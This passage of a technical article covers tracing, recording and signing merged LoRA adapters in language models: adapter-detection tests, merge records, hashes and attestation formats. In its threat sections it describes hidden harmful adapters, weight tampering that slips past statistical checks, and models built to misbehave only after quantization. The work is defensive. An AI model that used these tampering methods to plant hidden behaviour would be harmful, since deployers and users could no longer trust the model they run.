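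At these rates, a positive result is much more informative than a negative one. Suppose an investigator thinks the merge is equally likely to contain this adapter or a twin. A positive result raises the probability of this adapter from 50% to about 91%, while a negative result lowers it only to about 34%. In a dispute over copying, the obvious defence is that the merge contains a twin, because two developers can easily train the same base on the same public dataset.

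An uncompressed merge would allow a stricter check. A plain sum of two rank-16 adapters usually has rank 32 in each matrix. Subtracting the right multiple of an adapter in the merge lowers the rank to 16, while subtracting any multiple of a twin normally raises it to 48. Rounding blurs this difference, but the error is spread thinly over thousands of directions, so a reasonably large update should still stand out. The CLIP experiment can't show how well this check works, because compressing the mixtures to rank 16 removes the difference in rank.

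### From image models to language models

The mixtures in the CLIP experiment combined adapters from different bases, whose updates are almost perpendicular, whereas developers of language models usually combine adapters for one base. The CLIP adapters for different tasks on the same base were also nearly perpendicular, with a mean similarity of 0.014, and so were the refusal and grading updates that Choudhary and colleagues averaged. The test may therefore work for merges of different skills on one language model, although Kawamoto and colleagues did not try this.

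Unequal adapter sizes would be a bigger difficulty. The four Llama adapters that passed the audit by Aharon and colleagues had norms of 16.62, 1.73, 1.55 and 1.07. If they are perpendicular and each has a coefficient of 1, S has a length of about 16.8. The maths adapter then scores 0.99, the code adapter 0.10, and the general-language adapter 0.06. A twin of the maths adapter that was not in the merge would score about 0.42, four times the score of the code adapter, which was in the merge, so no single threshold could classify both correctly.

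Estimating each coefficient is more useful here. The investigator divides an adapter's estimated contribution b̂ by the norm of its update, which should give about 1 for all four adapters. The least-squares correction also matters more than it did for CLIP. If the maths adapter has a similarity of 0.014 to the general-language adapter, it adds about 0.23 to an inner product that should be 1.07, an error of more than 20%. Least squares removes this error as long as both adapters are in the register.

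The merge rule and the number format affect an adapter's score and its estimated coefficient differently. If DARE drops 90% of the entries in a single adapter and scales up the rest, the score falls from 1 to about 0.32, but the estimated coefficient remains correct on average. Rounding can reduce both, as it did in the Nemotron merge by Sandha and colleagues.

Subtracting the wrong base is more damaging. If the difference between two releases is ten times as large as the combined update and unrelated to it in direction, a score of 0.71 falls to 0.07. Someone who guesses the wrong base could then conclude that none of the registered adapters is in the merge.

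A weight test can also find adapters that behaviour doesn't reveal. When Kawamoto and colleagues added the adapters for six other CLIP models to a model without its own adapter, average accuracy only changed from 59.85% to 59.91%, but the inner products could still detect the adapters' updates in the weights.

### Watermarks in merged adapters

A developer who expects others to merge their adapter can plant an identifying mark in it before release. Kawamoto and colleagues mention two designs. LoRA-FP embeds the mark during the adapter's training. LoRA-Key, made for image generators, puts the mark in a separate adapter that the developer combines with the one they want to protect. A secret mark could distinguish an adapter from an independently trained twin, which would not contain the mark.

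Whether the mark survives depends on its form and on the merge. Suppose the developer adds a faint secret pattern to the weights and later looks for it with an inner product. A weighted sum multiplies the pattern by the adapter's coefficient, so a coefficient of 0.25 leaves a quarter of its strength. DARE preserves the pattern's expected strength but adds noise. TIES is more likely to remove the pattern because it trims small values, and a faint pattern spread over many weights consists mostly of small values. Rounding can also erase it.

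Other marks are behaviours, such as a fixed reply to a secret question. Whether these marks survive a merge is harder to predict from the coefficients. The reply may stay the same until other adapters make a different reply slightly more likely, and then disappear all at once.

Thakur and Khoury cite a 2022 survey of watermarks for image classifiers, which found none that reliably survived fine-tuning and pruning (setting some weights to zero). That result may not carry over to merged language-model adapters, but it is a reason not to treat a missing mark as proof that an adapter is absent. Finding the mark is much stronger evidence that the adapter is present, provided that its developer kept the mark secret. Watermarking can't help identify adapters already published without a mark.

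### Adapters outside the register

The inner-product test can only find adapters that are in its register. Cisco's kit comes with fingerprints of about 150 base models, which covers a good part of the widely used ones. There are far more adapters, and companies never publish some of them. A larger register also produces more false alarms. If it holds 100,000 adapters and the test wrongly accepts one in a thousand, the test will report about 100 adapters that are not in the merge. Adapters trained on the same popular datasets would make this worse, because they are nearly identical.

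If an adapter is not in the register, the investigator can examine only the remainder of S after subtracting every adapter that the test found. The size of this remainder shows how much of the merge is unexplained. In the Llama example, omitting the code adapter from the register would leave only about 1% of the squared length of S unexplained, which is easy to mistake for rounding error. A low-rank remainder is probably a real update, but a remainder of rank 16 could come from one rank-16 adapter or two rank-8 adapters. No calculation on the remainder can distinguish these cases, because different adapters can have the same sum, so the adapters used could be identified only from a record made at the time of the merge.

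The investigator can still find out what the unexplained part does by adding it alone to the base model and testing the result. If the model then writes better code or starts to comply with harmful requests, an unregistered adapter probably contributed that behaviour. The test does not show who made the adapter or what data they used.

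## What must be recorded so that a merge can be checked and rebuilt?

A merge record is a machine-readable list of the inputs, settings, software and output of a merge. No one can tell from the merged weights alone which of many possible sets of adapters produced them. The developer knows which adapters were used at the time of the merge and can save that information with a few lines of code. With the record, an investigator can later check the inputs for mistakes, and anyone with the same files can repeat the merge.

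### The fields and the errors they expose

A field belongs in the record if leaving it out would let an error pass or make the merge impossible to repeat. The errors in the earlier sections lead to this list:

| Field | Problem that it exposes |
|---|---|
| Name, revision and file hashes of the base model | Wrong release, or new files under an old name |
| Name, revision and file hashes of each adapter | Wrong or updated adapter |
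| Base model that each adapter declares | Base mismatch |
| Rank, α and scaling rule, with any exceptions by layer | Update too strong or too weak |
| Coefficient of each adapter | Same |
| Merge method and its parameters | Different trimming or sign rule |
| Order of the adapters | Different rounding, or a different result from methods that work in sequence |
| Random seed and type of processor | Different random draws in DARE |
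| Number format of the base, the arithmetic and the output | Updates lost in rounding |
| Hashes of the tokenizer and chat template | Input that the model did not see in training |
| Software versions | Bugs and changed defaults |
| Hash of the output | A different file in circulation |

On Hugging Face, a revision can identify one saved state of a repository, which lets someone download the same files again. If the developer gives no revision, the loading software uses whatever is on the main branch at the time. A hash confirms that the files are the right ones, wherever they came from.

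An adapter's configuration file needs its own hash, because someone could change α or the scaling rule there without changing the hash of the weights file.

The order of the adapters hardly matters for plain addition at high precision, but it does matter if the tool rounds after every step or if the method removes from each update its overlap with earlier ones. With DARE, the order can also decide which adapter gets which random numbers, so swapping two adapters under the same seed may change which parts of each update are kept. Recording the seed alone is not enough, because PyTorch, the library beneath most of these tools, produces different random numbers on a CPU and a GPU from the same seed.

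Software versions matter even when nobody has made a mistake. One release of PEFT corrected the merging of OFT adapters, a different type from LoRA, and adapters trained with earlier versions became incompatible with that release.

### A record for the four-adapter Llama merge

Aharon and colleagues documented their merge better than most, so it is a fair test. The record below covers their task arithmetic merge with λ = 0.5. Each hash shows the first 16 of the 64 digits in a standard SHA-256 hash.

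```
BASE
  name                 NousResearch/Meta-Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct
  revision             MISSING
  hash                 e3622c38fbff0f8d
                       (configuration + first three weight files)

ADAPTER 1: code
  name                 yangao381/FlowerTune-Code-Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-PEFT
  weights hash         44cba627372a7400
  r, alpha             32, 64

ADAPTER 2: maths
  name                 kai-xu/Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-MATH-Finetuned-LoRA
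  weights hash         282fb3324fe8dd6e
  r, alpha             8, 8

ADAPTER 3: general language
  name                 zjudai/flowertune-general-nlp-lora-llama-3.1-8b-instruct
  weights hash         355d9b0d9469f652
  r, alpha             32, 64

ADAPTER 4: medical
  name                 yangao381/FlowerTune-Medical-Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-PEFT
  weights hash         238d48683a228306
  r, alpha             32, 64

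ALL ADAPTERS
  revision             MISSING
  configuration hash   MISSING
  declared base        reported as matching; exact text MISSING
  scaling rule         MISSING (alpha/r or alpha/sqrt(r))

MERGE
  method               task arithmetic
  coefficients         0.5 for each adapter
  order                code, maths, general language, medical
  random seed          not needed for this method
  stored format        bf16, no quantization
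  precision of sum     MISSING
  tokenizer hash       MISSING
  template hash        MISSING
  software versions    MISSING

OUTPUT
  hash                 MISSING
```

Someone with the adapter files could fill some of these gaps. The paper reports the norm of each update with the multiplier included, for example 1.73 for the code adapter. At rank 32, the two scaling rules give norms that differ by a factor of 5.7, so calculating both and comparing them with the reported norm would show which rule the team used.

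The numerical precision of the sum is harder to determine. Aharon and colleagues describe the merge both as a sequence of steps and as a single combined update, and these can produce different weights if the software rounds after each step. Their published code may answer this for someone who knows which version they ran.

Without an output hash, the merges can be compared only by their benchmark scores, which can change for other reasons. The team attributes the small difference between its two GSM8K scores for plain addition to updates in the testing software. DARE's score fell by 4.2 points in the later run, from 0.622 to 0.580, while none of the other four methods' scores changed by more than 1.2 points. A new random draw could plausibly explain DARE's larger drop. The team gives a seed of 1234 for its evaluations but doesn't say whether that seed also controlled DARE's draws.

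The first 16 digits of a file's hash are enough to catch an accidental change. But an adapter maker who wants to swap files later could prepare two files with the same first 16 digits in about four billion attempts, which is feasible on one computer. Recording all 64 digits prevents this and takes no extra work.

### The part of the base without a hash

The base hash in this record covers the configuration file and the first three weight files. Llama 3.1 8B normally comes in four weight files, as PaddleNLP's *Meta-Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct Files* shows, so the hash leaves one out. It also leaves out the tokenizer files.

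The fourth file probably contains the output matrix, which turns the model's final state into scores for the next token, along with the final normalisation layer and three pieces of the last block. An index that a file-conversion bot prepared for mayacinka's *Admiral-Llama-3-8B*, a model derived from Llama 3, lists these contents for its fourth file. Llama 3 has matrices of the same shapes, and its four files have nearly the same sizes. The fourth file makes up 1.17 of the model's 16.06 GB, or about 7%.

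An accidental mix-up between Llama 3 and 3.1 is unlikely to go unnoticed because of this gap, since further training would have changed the first three files too. But the check could miss a damaged fourth file, or an output matrix that someone deliberately changed to make the model favour particular words. One of the pieces in the last block is also a matrix that LoRA adapters often target.

A complete entry for the base takes only a few more lines. Positron AI redistributes the same Meta model as the starting point for its quantized versions. positron-ai's *Llama 3.1 8B Instruct* gives the exact revision in Meta's repository and a full SHA-256 hash for each of the four weight files. It describes the tokenizer and configuration files as identical to Meta's but lists no hashes for them. Aharon and colleagues used the NousResearch copy, so someone would have to compare the files before adding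 these values to the record above.

### What merging tools and model pages save

An adapter's PEFT configuration file records its rank, α and scaling rule. The base model's name and revision in that file are weaker evidence, because Hugging Face makes both optional and the name can be a path on the developer's own drive, which doesn't identify the model to anyone else. A reply in *Proper way of saving/loading models for complex workflows*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, recommends overwriting the base name with a local path so that the adapter loads correctly. This is a reasonable fix for one user, but it deletes the base model's public name. The merged checkpoint runs without the adapter configuration, so these settings are easily lost when the developer exports it.

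Arcee AI's *mergekit* saves more of what a rebuild needs. The main fields in its configuration cover the source models, method, parameters, number format, tokenizer and chat template, but none holds a file hash, random seed or software version. The configuration also doesn't show which processor did the arithmetic, because the user requests a GPU with a command-line option.

The effects of some settings also depend on the source models. If the user sets the chat template to "auto", MergeKit picks the most common one among the source models. If the tokenizer setting is "union", it combines their vocabularies and fills in missing token vectors, sometimes with an average. Two merges with the same configuration can therefore have different templates or vocabularies if a source model changes between them. The record must include the setting, so that the merge can be repeated, and a hash of the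 resulting files, so that it can be checked.

The configuration can be published with the weights. For example, mergekit-community's *mergekit-slerp-eundxnq* includes a 433-byte copy. MergeKit also generates a description page, but Arcee AI tells users that they may edit or rewrite it.

When nobody keeps the configuration, even the person who made the merge may be unable to reconstruct it. In *MergeKit YAML Config*, mrfakename asked a model's maker for the file. The maker no longer had the original and sent a substitute, which listed folders on a Windows computer and named Mistral 7B twice. The maker then explained that the real merge had used two different fine-tuned models, but did not name them.

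Such gaps carry over into later models. *Untitled LoRA Model (1)* is an adapter extracted from a merged model using MergeKit. Its page gives the command and the rank, but identifies the source only as `merged_model`. Anyone who merges this adapter can record its hash accurately without knowing what went into it.

### Lineage on Hugging Face

Hugging Face lets developers name a model's parents in the `base_model` field of its description page. According to the *Hub documentation*, the field takes one name or a list, and the site infers whether the model is an adapter, a merge, a quantized version or a fine-tuned model. Developers can also set the relationship type themselves. All of this is optional, because a model can be published without a description page, according to the *LLM Course documentation*.

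The field is useful for finding related models, but it doesn't hold enough detail to rebuild a merge. A list for the four-adapter Llama merge could name the base and the four adapters, but not their coefficients, revisions or hashes. A reader might also have to open each entry to find out which was the base.

Converting a model to another file format can also break the chain of links to its source models. In *Add base_model*, a Hugging Face employee, julien-c, proposed adding the `base_model` field to a converted model's page. Another user pointed out that merges already used this field for their source models, and asked for a separate field for the original of a conversion. julien-c replied that the site had chosen one field for fine-tuned, merged and quantized models alike. A reader can follow the links back through several generations if every developer filled in the field.

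The dataset behind *Charting and Navigating Hugging Face's Model Atlas* (2025) shows that developers often don't follow one convention. In its Hugging Face metadata, which runs up to March 2025, some parent-model entries are empty, and the relationship type has 11 different values, although the documentation names four. The dataset doesn't include a measure of how complete the records are, and counting the empty entries wouldn't provide one, because a model trained from scratch has no parent to declare.

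In the survey by Aharon and colleagues, 18 of 80 adapters (22.5%) failed to load, and all 18 lacked a usable configuration or weights file. This figure is for adapters rather than finished merges.

### SPDX and CycloneDX

Companies that need to list the parts of their software often use SPDX, a format from the Linux Foundation, or CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP. CycloneDX has covered AI models since version 1.5 in 2023, and SPDX since version 3.0 in 2024.

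A CycloneDX entry for a model must have a type and a name, but file hashes are optional. An optional "pedigree" section can list the model's ancestors, with free-text notes. A "formulation" section can describe the steps, inputs and outputs of the process that made the model. SPDX can link a model to its ancestors and store training settings as name-value pairs. Its separate fields for software builds can hold the inputs and parameters of a merge.

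A developer could fit the whole merge record into either format, but neither has a standard field for a merge coefficient or a LoRA scaling rule. One tool might write `weight: 0.5` and another `lambda: 0.5` for the same setting, and a program comparing the two files would treat them as different settings. A file can also satisfy the format while leaving out everything needed to rebuild the merge. Companies that exchange merged models would therefore have to agree on names for these settings and require the relevant fields.

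### Repeating the merge

To test a record, a verifier downloads the inputs by revision, checks their hashes against the recorded ones, installs the recorded software and runs the merge again. If the output hash matches, the record contains a correct recipe for those weights. The test takes little compute compared with training, since MergeKit can run merges entirely on a CPU or with 8 GB of graphics memory.

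A merge can be rebuilt exactly and still be a bad one. If a developer merged the storytelling adapter for Llama 3 into Llama 3.1, the merge would rebuild perfectly, and the verifier would find the mistake only by comparing the declared bases. The test also covers only the merge, so if the developer trained the model further afterwards, as Cohere did with Command A, the record needs the hash of the checkpoint from before that training.

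Identical weights can have different file hashes. For example, the bot that prepared the index for mayacinka's model was offering a safetensors copy of the weights alongside the original PyTorch files. The two formats arrange the same numbers differently, so their file hashes differ. Splitting a model into larger or smaller files also changes the hashes. A developer can avoid this problem by also hashing each weight matrix separately, using its name, shape, number format and values.

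### Why two machines can get different weights

Computers round after each addition, so a sum can depend on the order in which its terms are added. In float32, a common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, but subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Each entry of a LoRA update BA is a sum of r products, and different processors or software libraries may add these in different orders.

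Rounding the merged weights to bf16 removes most of the differences, because each bf16 step spans 65,536 float32 steps. Suppose two machines' results differ by one float32 step on every weight. About one weight in 65,536 will then round to different bf16 values, or about 100,000 of the 7 billion weights that LoRA adapters usually target. The real number should be much smaller, because both machines start from the same base weights and their results differ only in the small update, but even one difference would change the hash.

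The most direct way to get identical weights is to repeat the merge with the same software on the same type of processor. Another is to do the arithmetic in float64 and round to bf16 only at the end. One bf16 step spans about 35 trillion float64 steps, so results that differ by one float64 step on two machines would almost always round to the same saved weights. Float64 arithmetic is slower, but a merge is a short calculation.

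If exact equality isn't possible, the verifier has to choose a tolerance, and an obvious choice can be far too loose. Suppose the verifier accepts any rebuild whose weights are all within one bf16 step of the published values. The general-language adapter has a norm of 1.07. If its update is spread evenly over the model's 1.3 billion attention weights and merged at λ = 0.5, it changes each weight by about 0.000015. For a weight near 0.01, one bf16 step is about 0.00006, four times that change. A rebuild that left out the whole adapter could therefore pass, or come close to passing.

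Counting how many weights differ is a much better test. Leaving out that adapter would change roughly one attention weight in five, while the float32 disagreement above changes at most about one in 65,536. A verifier could accept a rebuild if fewer than one weight in 10,000 differs and none differs by more than one step. Passing this test would be strong evidence that the recorded adapters and coefficients account for nearly all of the file.

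The limit would still allow changes to as many as 700,000 of the 7 billion weights, whether or not rounding caused them. Someone tampering with the published file could try to stay within that limit. A verifier who has rebuilt the merge from trusted inputs can avoid this risk by using their own copy instead of the published one.

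## What do signatures prove about a merged model?

A merge record is a text file, so anyone who replaces the merged weights can rewrite the record to match. A digital signature makes such a change detectable because it shows that the holder of a particular key signed that exact text, but it does not show that the text is true. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) likewise warns against treating signed provenance as automatic proof that a system is safe or does what its users need.

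### From signed inputs to a signed merge

Suppose a developer merges four adapters into Llama 3.1 8B and wants other people to be able to check the result. A complete chain has six steps:

1. The suppliers of the base model and the adapters hash every file they publish, including configuration and tokenizer files.
2. Each supplier signs its list of hashes with a private key, which it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key but cannot forge one with it.
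3. The developer checks the signatures, hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the lists.
4. The developer runs the merge.
5. The developer hashes the output files and signs an attestation that contains the input hashes, the merge settings and the output hashes.
6. Whoever deploys the model checks the attestation and hashes the files again before loading them.

One signature over the whole list is safer than a signature for each file. With separate signatures, someone could pair the weights from one release with the tokenizer from another, and every signature would still be valid. *Signing ML Artifacts*, which the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) approved in September 2025, recommends a single signed list. It also advises producers to sign as early as possible and users to verify just before loading, because someone could alter the files in between.

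The verifier also has to check who signed the model. Anyone can create a key pair and put a valid signature on an altered model, so a check that accepts every valid signature gives no protection.

Hashing takes little time compared with training. At 1 GB per second, hashing the 16 GB of Llama 3.1 8B takes 16 seconds. But merging even a small adapter usually changes matrices throughout the model, so the developer has to hash all the weight files again. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) criticises current methods for requiring this even after minor updates. For very large models, CoSAI suggests hashing portions of each file in parallel.

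### Which formats can describe several parents?

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format for signing a model's files. OpenSSF is the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. An OMS signature is a separate file, kept beside the model, that contains a list of the model files' hashes and a signature over that list. Signers can use their own keys, company certificates or Sigstore.

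Sigstore is a public signing service that lets people sign without managing a long-lived key. According to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026), the signer logs in with an existing identity, such as a GitHub account, and receives a short-lived certificate. Sigstore then records the signature in a transparency log, a public list where new entries can be added but old ones can't be secretly changed or removed.

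OMS has an optional section for additional facts, but in June 2025 Maruseac and colleagues wrote that support for it was still to come. CoSAI also listed signed provenance attestations among the plans for future releases of the OpenSSF software. OMS can therefore show that nobody has changed a merged model since its developer signed it, but it offers no standard way to name the parent models.

in-toto, a general format for signed statements about software, is more flexible. As in-toto's *Statement layer specification* sets out, a statement identifies one or more files by hash and adds a body of a declared type. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) explains that SLSA uses this structure for its records of how someone built a piece of software. SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is a set of security guidelines with a recommended attestation format. Its dependency field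 takes a list, so an attestation for the Llama merge could look like this in simplified form:

```
subject               merged model, with the hash of each file
predicateType         SLSA provenance
externalParameters    task arithmetic, coefficient 0.5 for each adapter
resolvedDependencies  base model and four adapters, with hashes
builder               whoever ran the merge
```

SLSA's fields are general, so developers would have to agree on names for the coefficients and other merge settings, as they would with SPDX and CycloneDX.

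C2PA, a standard best known for recording the origin of images and video, can also cover models. In C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, a signed record lists a model's "ingredients", and the entries can include links and hashes. A LoRA adapter's ingredients are its base model and its training dataset.

C2PA offers two ways to describe an adapter that stays separate at run time. One treats the adapter as a fine-tuned model with the base among its ingredients, which works only if the reader knows that an adapter can't run alone. The other treats the base and the adapter as an ensemble, a set of models that produce an answer together. This makes the dependence explicit but lists the base twice, and version 2.2 of the guidance leaves how to represent ensembles for later. A merge is simpler to describe because it produces one model. A developer could list the base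 and all the adapters as that model's ingredients, although the guidance gives no example of this.

| Format | Several parents | Coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| OMS | No standard field | No standard field |
| SLSA provenance in an in-toto statement | Yes, in the list of dependencies | Yes, under names that the developer chooses |
| C2PA | Yes, as ingredients, but without guidance for merges | No field in the guidance |

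CoSAI recommends OMS and describes three levels of maturity for organisations that sign models. At level 1, the producer signs the finished files. Level 2, which a merge needs, adds verifiable links from a model to the models it depends on. Level 3 adds structured statements about how the producer made the model and what properties it has, so software can check them against an organisation's rules before deployment.

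### Adoption by 2026

NVIDIA's catalogue, NGC, is the clearest case of routine signing. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all the models it publishes there with OMS since March 2025. The announcement's example is a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. NVIDIA signs with its own key just before publication, so the signature shows that a user has the files NVIDIA published. The user still has to trust NVIDIA that those files match Meta's originals.

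OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) also says that Kaggle, Google's model-sharing site, uses OMS, but then describes an experiment with a prototype. In the prototype, Kaggle automatically signs each model during upload with the identity of the uploader's account. The signature therefore shows which account uploaded the files, which helps against someone posing as Meta, but it doesn't show who trained the model.

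Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), released in October 2025, was still the newest version of the OMS tool in May 2026, and its developers classified it as alpha. Neither NVIDIA nor OpenSSF reports routine use of signed attestations that link a merged model to its parents.

### A file changed after signing

Suppose someone changes the output matrix in the fourth weight file of Llama 3.1 so that the model favours a certain word. The incomplete base hash that Aharon and colleagues published would miss this change, but a signed list of every file's hash would catch it because the altered file would have a different hash. The attacker couldn't sign a new list as Meta without Meta's private key.

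This protection also works when the file comes from a mirror site or a colleague's disk, so users don't have to trust whoever delivered it. The protection begins only when the producer signs, so if an employee swaps the weights between the end of training and publication, the signature will cover the swapped weights. CoSAI therefore recommends one attestation at the end of training and another at publication, so that a verifier can compare them.

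### A correctly signed adapter for the wrong base

The Llama 3 storytelling adapter sharply lowered a merged model's maths score in the test by Aharon and colleagues. Suppose its maker signs it, and a developer merges it into Llama 3.1 and signs a truthful attestation. The files of both the adapter and the base match their signed hashes, and the merged model still passes every check.

A rule that compares each adapter's declared base with the base in the merge would stop this. Most developers would have to add it themselves, because common filters check for other faults. Aharon and colleagues point to a project that reused about 1,000 public adapters for the same Llama model and filtered out only those with the wrong matrix shapes or invalid numbers. An adapter for a neighbouring release passes both filters. C2PA's guidance warns only that an adapter can't practically be reused on a model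 with a different architecture.

The comparison works best with hashes, because one model can have several names. If the adapter's maker signs a C2PA record containing the base model's hash, the rule can compare that hash with the one in the merge attestation. The rule would also flag an adapter trained on a 4-bit copy and merged into the 16-bit original. The developer still needs a list of equivalent copies in other file formats.

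The developer should apply the rule before merging, and whoever deploys the model can apply it again if the merge attestation includes each adapter's declared base. CoSAI expects organisations to keep such rules in a deployment policy, separate from the signature check. The rule cannot detect a wrong base name or hash that the adapter maker has signed.

### A false statement by the merging party

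Suppose the developer secretly adds a fifth adapter that makes the model more willing to answer harmful requests, and lists only four in the attestation. The false list still passes every check, because the output hashes are correct, the developer's signature is valid, and the right base model is recorded for all four listed adapters.

An independent party can expose the lie by repeating the merge from the listed inputs, because the fifth adapter would normally change far more weights than rounding does. Outsiders can't do this if even one adapter is private, since the merge requires every input. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) propose that independent parties rebuild quantized models and publish signed results in a transparency log, so that other users don't have to repeat the work. The same arrangement would suit merged models.

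The alternative is to run the merge on a build service that the developer doesn't control and let the service sign the attestation. *package v1*, the documentation of a programming library for SLSA records, defines the builder as everyone who has to be trusted to run the build and record it faithfully. If the developer runs the merge on their own computer, they are the builder, and the attestation is only as reliable as they are.

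SLSA has three levels for builds. Level 1 requires a record of the build, level 2 requires a hosted service that signs the record, and level 3 requires the service to isolate builds from one another and from its signing keys. At level 3 the record must also contain every parameter through which an outsider can influence the build. The developer could still supply a script that downloads the fifth adapter during the merge. The record would identify the script, but a verifier would have to read the script to find the download, or accept only known versions of a merging tool.

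An attack in May 2026 on npm, the main repository for JavaScript packages, showed what can go wrong at level 2. SLSA (2026) describes how the attackers proposed a code change to the TanStack project, whose automated system ran the code with the project's permissions. The code planted altered files in a shared cache. A later release job loaded these files, which stole the job's login token from memory and used it to publish malicious packages. The attackers compromised 84 package files from TanStack, and the attack spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral.

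The TanStack packages carried valid attestations with the correct repository and release process, so a rule requiring the expected builder would have accepted them. According to SLSA, level 3 isolation would have prevented the cache attack. Both release jobs had also failed, so an alert for packages published by failed jobs could have caught the problem within minutes.

A merging service has the same weakness if its jobs share a cache of downloaded models, because one job could replace the base model that another job uses. The service could detect the replacement by hashing each input after reading it from the cache and comparing the hash with the supplier's signed list. This check would not stop malicious code in the merging software from stealing the token.

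### Stolen keys

A thief with a supplier's private key can sign anything in the supplier's name. CoSAI cites the attack on the software company SolarWinds as an example of a leaked key, but SLSA describes that attack as malicious code planted in the build system. The difference matters because protecting keys better doesn't help if a compromised build system produces the files that the company then signs.

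Sigstore guards against key theft by using short-lived certificates, which leave no permanent key to steal. Suppliers can also check its log for signatures they did not make. The npm attackers got around the short-lived certificates by stealing a token and using it while it was still valid. The log helps only if someone watches it, and it doesn't show which site distributed a file, as *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* points out.

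Suppliers who keep long-lived signing keys also need a safe way to distribute the matching public keys. NVIDIA tells users to download its certificate from the NGC service, which also supplies the models. Someone who took control of that service could replace the model, the signature and the certificate together. A user who saved the certificate earlier, or got it through another channel, would notice the change.

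### Unsigned upstream models

If the suppliers haven't signed their files, the developer can still hash them on arrival and include the hashes in the merge attestation. This catches any later replacement and lets other people check that they have the same files. It gives no evidence of who made the files or whether someone altered them before the download.

SLSA rates a product independently of its dependencies, so a merged model could have a level 3 attestation even if none of its adapters had a signature. To judge the whole model, the verifier has to examine each parent and then the parents' parents. CoSAI expects gaps in these chains of parents and recommends systems that keep whatever partial verification is possible. For a merge, that could mean marking each input as signed or unsigned and letting the deployer decide whether to accept the unsigned ones.

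### Conversions that change every hash

Many people run a quantized copy of a model that someone else converted, often in GGUF, the llama.cpp file format. Quantization changes the files, so the hashes in the merge attestation and the original signature no longer match. The person who converted the model can sign the new copy, but that signature shows only who published it, not whether they tampered with the weights during conversion.

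Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, of which 198 contained usable files. None recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion under known conditions. For 148, the source weights and any calibration data were available, and only the details of the conversion software and how it was compiled were missing.

They then tried to rebuild eight quantized files from four Qwen repositories. The published descriptions were enough for only one. With two more settings, they reproduced seven exactly on ordinary PC processors. These settings determine which matrices get more bits than the rest, and whether the compiled program rounds once or twice when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Rounding twice gave identical results on both types of processor for the four quantization types in their main comparison, with no measurable loss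 of quality in the one model they tested. The proposed change to llama.cpp that would make this possible was still awaiting approval in September 2026.

When a rebuild matches a model only approximately, tampering can go undetected. Liu and Tsai estimate that, in a model with 1.5 billion weights, about two million small changes could be hidden among the differences that untampered rebuilds produce. They also altered the numbers for a single token so slightly that their statistical tests did not detect the change, and the model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot".

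As a remedy, they propose that whoever converts a model sign an attestation listing the source's hash, the settings and the software build, which others can check by rebuilding the converted model. The attestation should also include the hash of the calibration file, which the software uses to identify the weights that matter most. When Liu and Tsai recomputed such a file from the same text, they got slightly different values, which changed 141 of the 335 arrays in the quantized model.

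SLSA's general fields could hold all of this but don't require it. Sharif has submitted a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards. The draft describes a signed chain that runs from training data through quantization to a model's answers. Liu and Tsai note that it includes a hash of the conversion tool, which identifies the tool but doesn't specify how to build an equivalent one on another type of computer.

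A quantized merge therefore needs one attestation for the merge and another for the conversion, and the merge's output hash must match the conversion's input hash. A harmful merge that was converted correctly would still pass both checks. Some attackers prepare models that behave normally at full precision and misbehave only after quantization, and an exact rebuild would reproduce that behaviour.

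## How can the record be tied to the model that answers a request?

A merge record and a signature on the weights identify the file that a developer published, but they don't show which model produced a particular answer. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a proposal for checking commercial model services, lists substitutions a provider could make without customers noticing, including a smaller model at busy times, a more heavily quantized copy, and a stored answer to a similar question. A server can also run the wrong model by mistake if it loads an old checkpoint or loses an adapter while running, as mlx-vlm's server did after the first request. The operator therefore needs evidence from the running server to connect an answer to a merge record.

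### When the mixture changes with every input

With run-time composition, one server shares a base model among many adapters, and there is no merged file to hash. If each request names its adapter, the operator only has to record which file was used. LoRA on the Go (LoGo), the system by Lee and colleagues, chooses adapters automatically by scoring 260 of them for each input and combining the top 20. The scoring takes about as much computation as generating one token. For each adapter i, the server takes the vector ΔWi h that the adapter adds to the output of one attention matrix in the model's last block, at the last token of the input, where h is the vector that enters the block. The adapter's score is either the length of that vector or the inverse of its entropy, which measures how strongly the vector is concentrated in a few entries. The server then divides each of the 20 highest scores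 by their sum to get multipliers that add up to one.

Suppose a server has three adapters and uses the two with the highest scores for each request. For a translation request, the adapters score 6, 3 and 1, so the server uses the first two with multipliers of 0.67 and 0.33. For a logic puzzle, they score 1, 2 and 6, so it uses the last two with multipliers of 0.25 and 0.75. The first adapter supplied most of the mixture for the translation, but it can't have caused a mistake in the puzzle's answer.

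The scoring rule can greatly affect accuracy. On Formal Fallacies, a set of logic problems, LoGo with a DeepSeek model and the same 260 adapters scored 48.7% when it used vector lengths and 0.0% when it used entropy. The test counts only exact matches, and the base model alone scored 0.7%, so the zero may partly reflect answers in the wrong format.

The log should contain the chosen adapters and their multipliers, because recomputing the choice later may give a different result. If the 20th and 21st scores are almost equal, a rounding difference can swap the two adapters. Lee and colleagues designed LoGo for adapter collections that change over time, so the same question can also get a different mixture a week later. Storing 20 full hashes and 20 multipliers takes about 720 bytes per request.

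### What a request log must hold

The adapters are only part of what determines an answer. Song describes what a provider would have to fix in advance for outsiders to check its answers, and most of it also belongs in a log:

- hashes of the base model and the active adapters, with the multipliers and number format
- the exact tokens that entered the model, including any hidden instructions and text from tools
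- versions of the tokenizer and chat template
- the sampling rule, which decides how the server picks each token from the model's probabilities, and the random seed
- the tokens of the answer, including any hidden reasoning, and the rule for stopping

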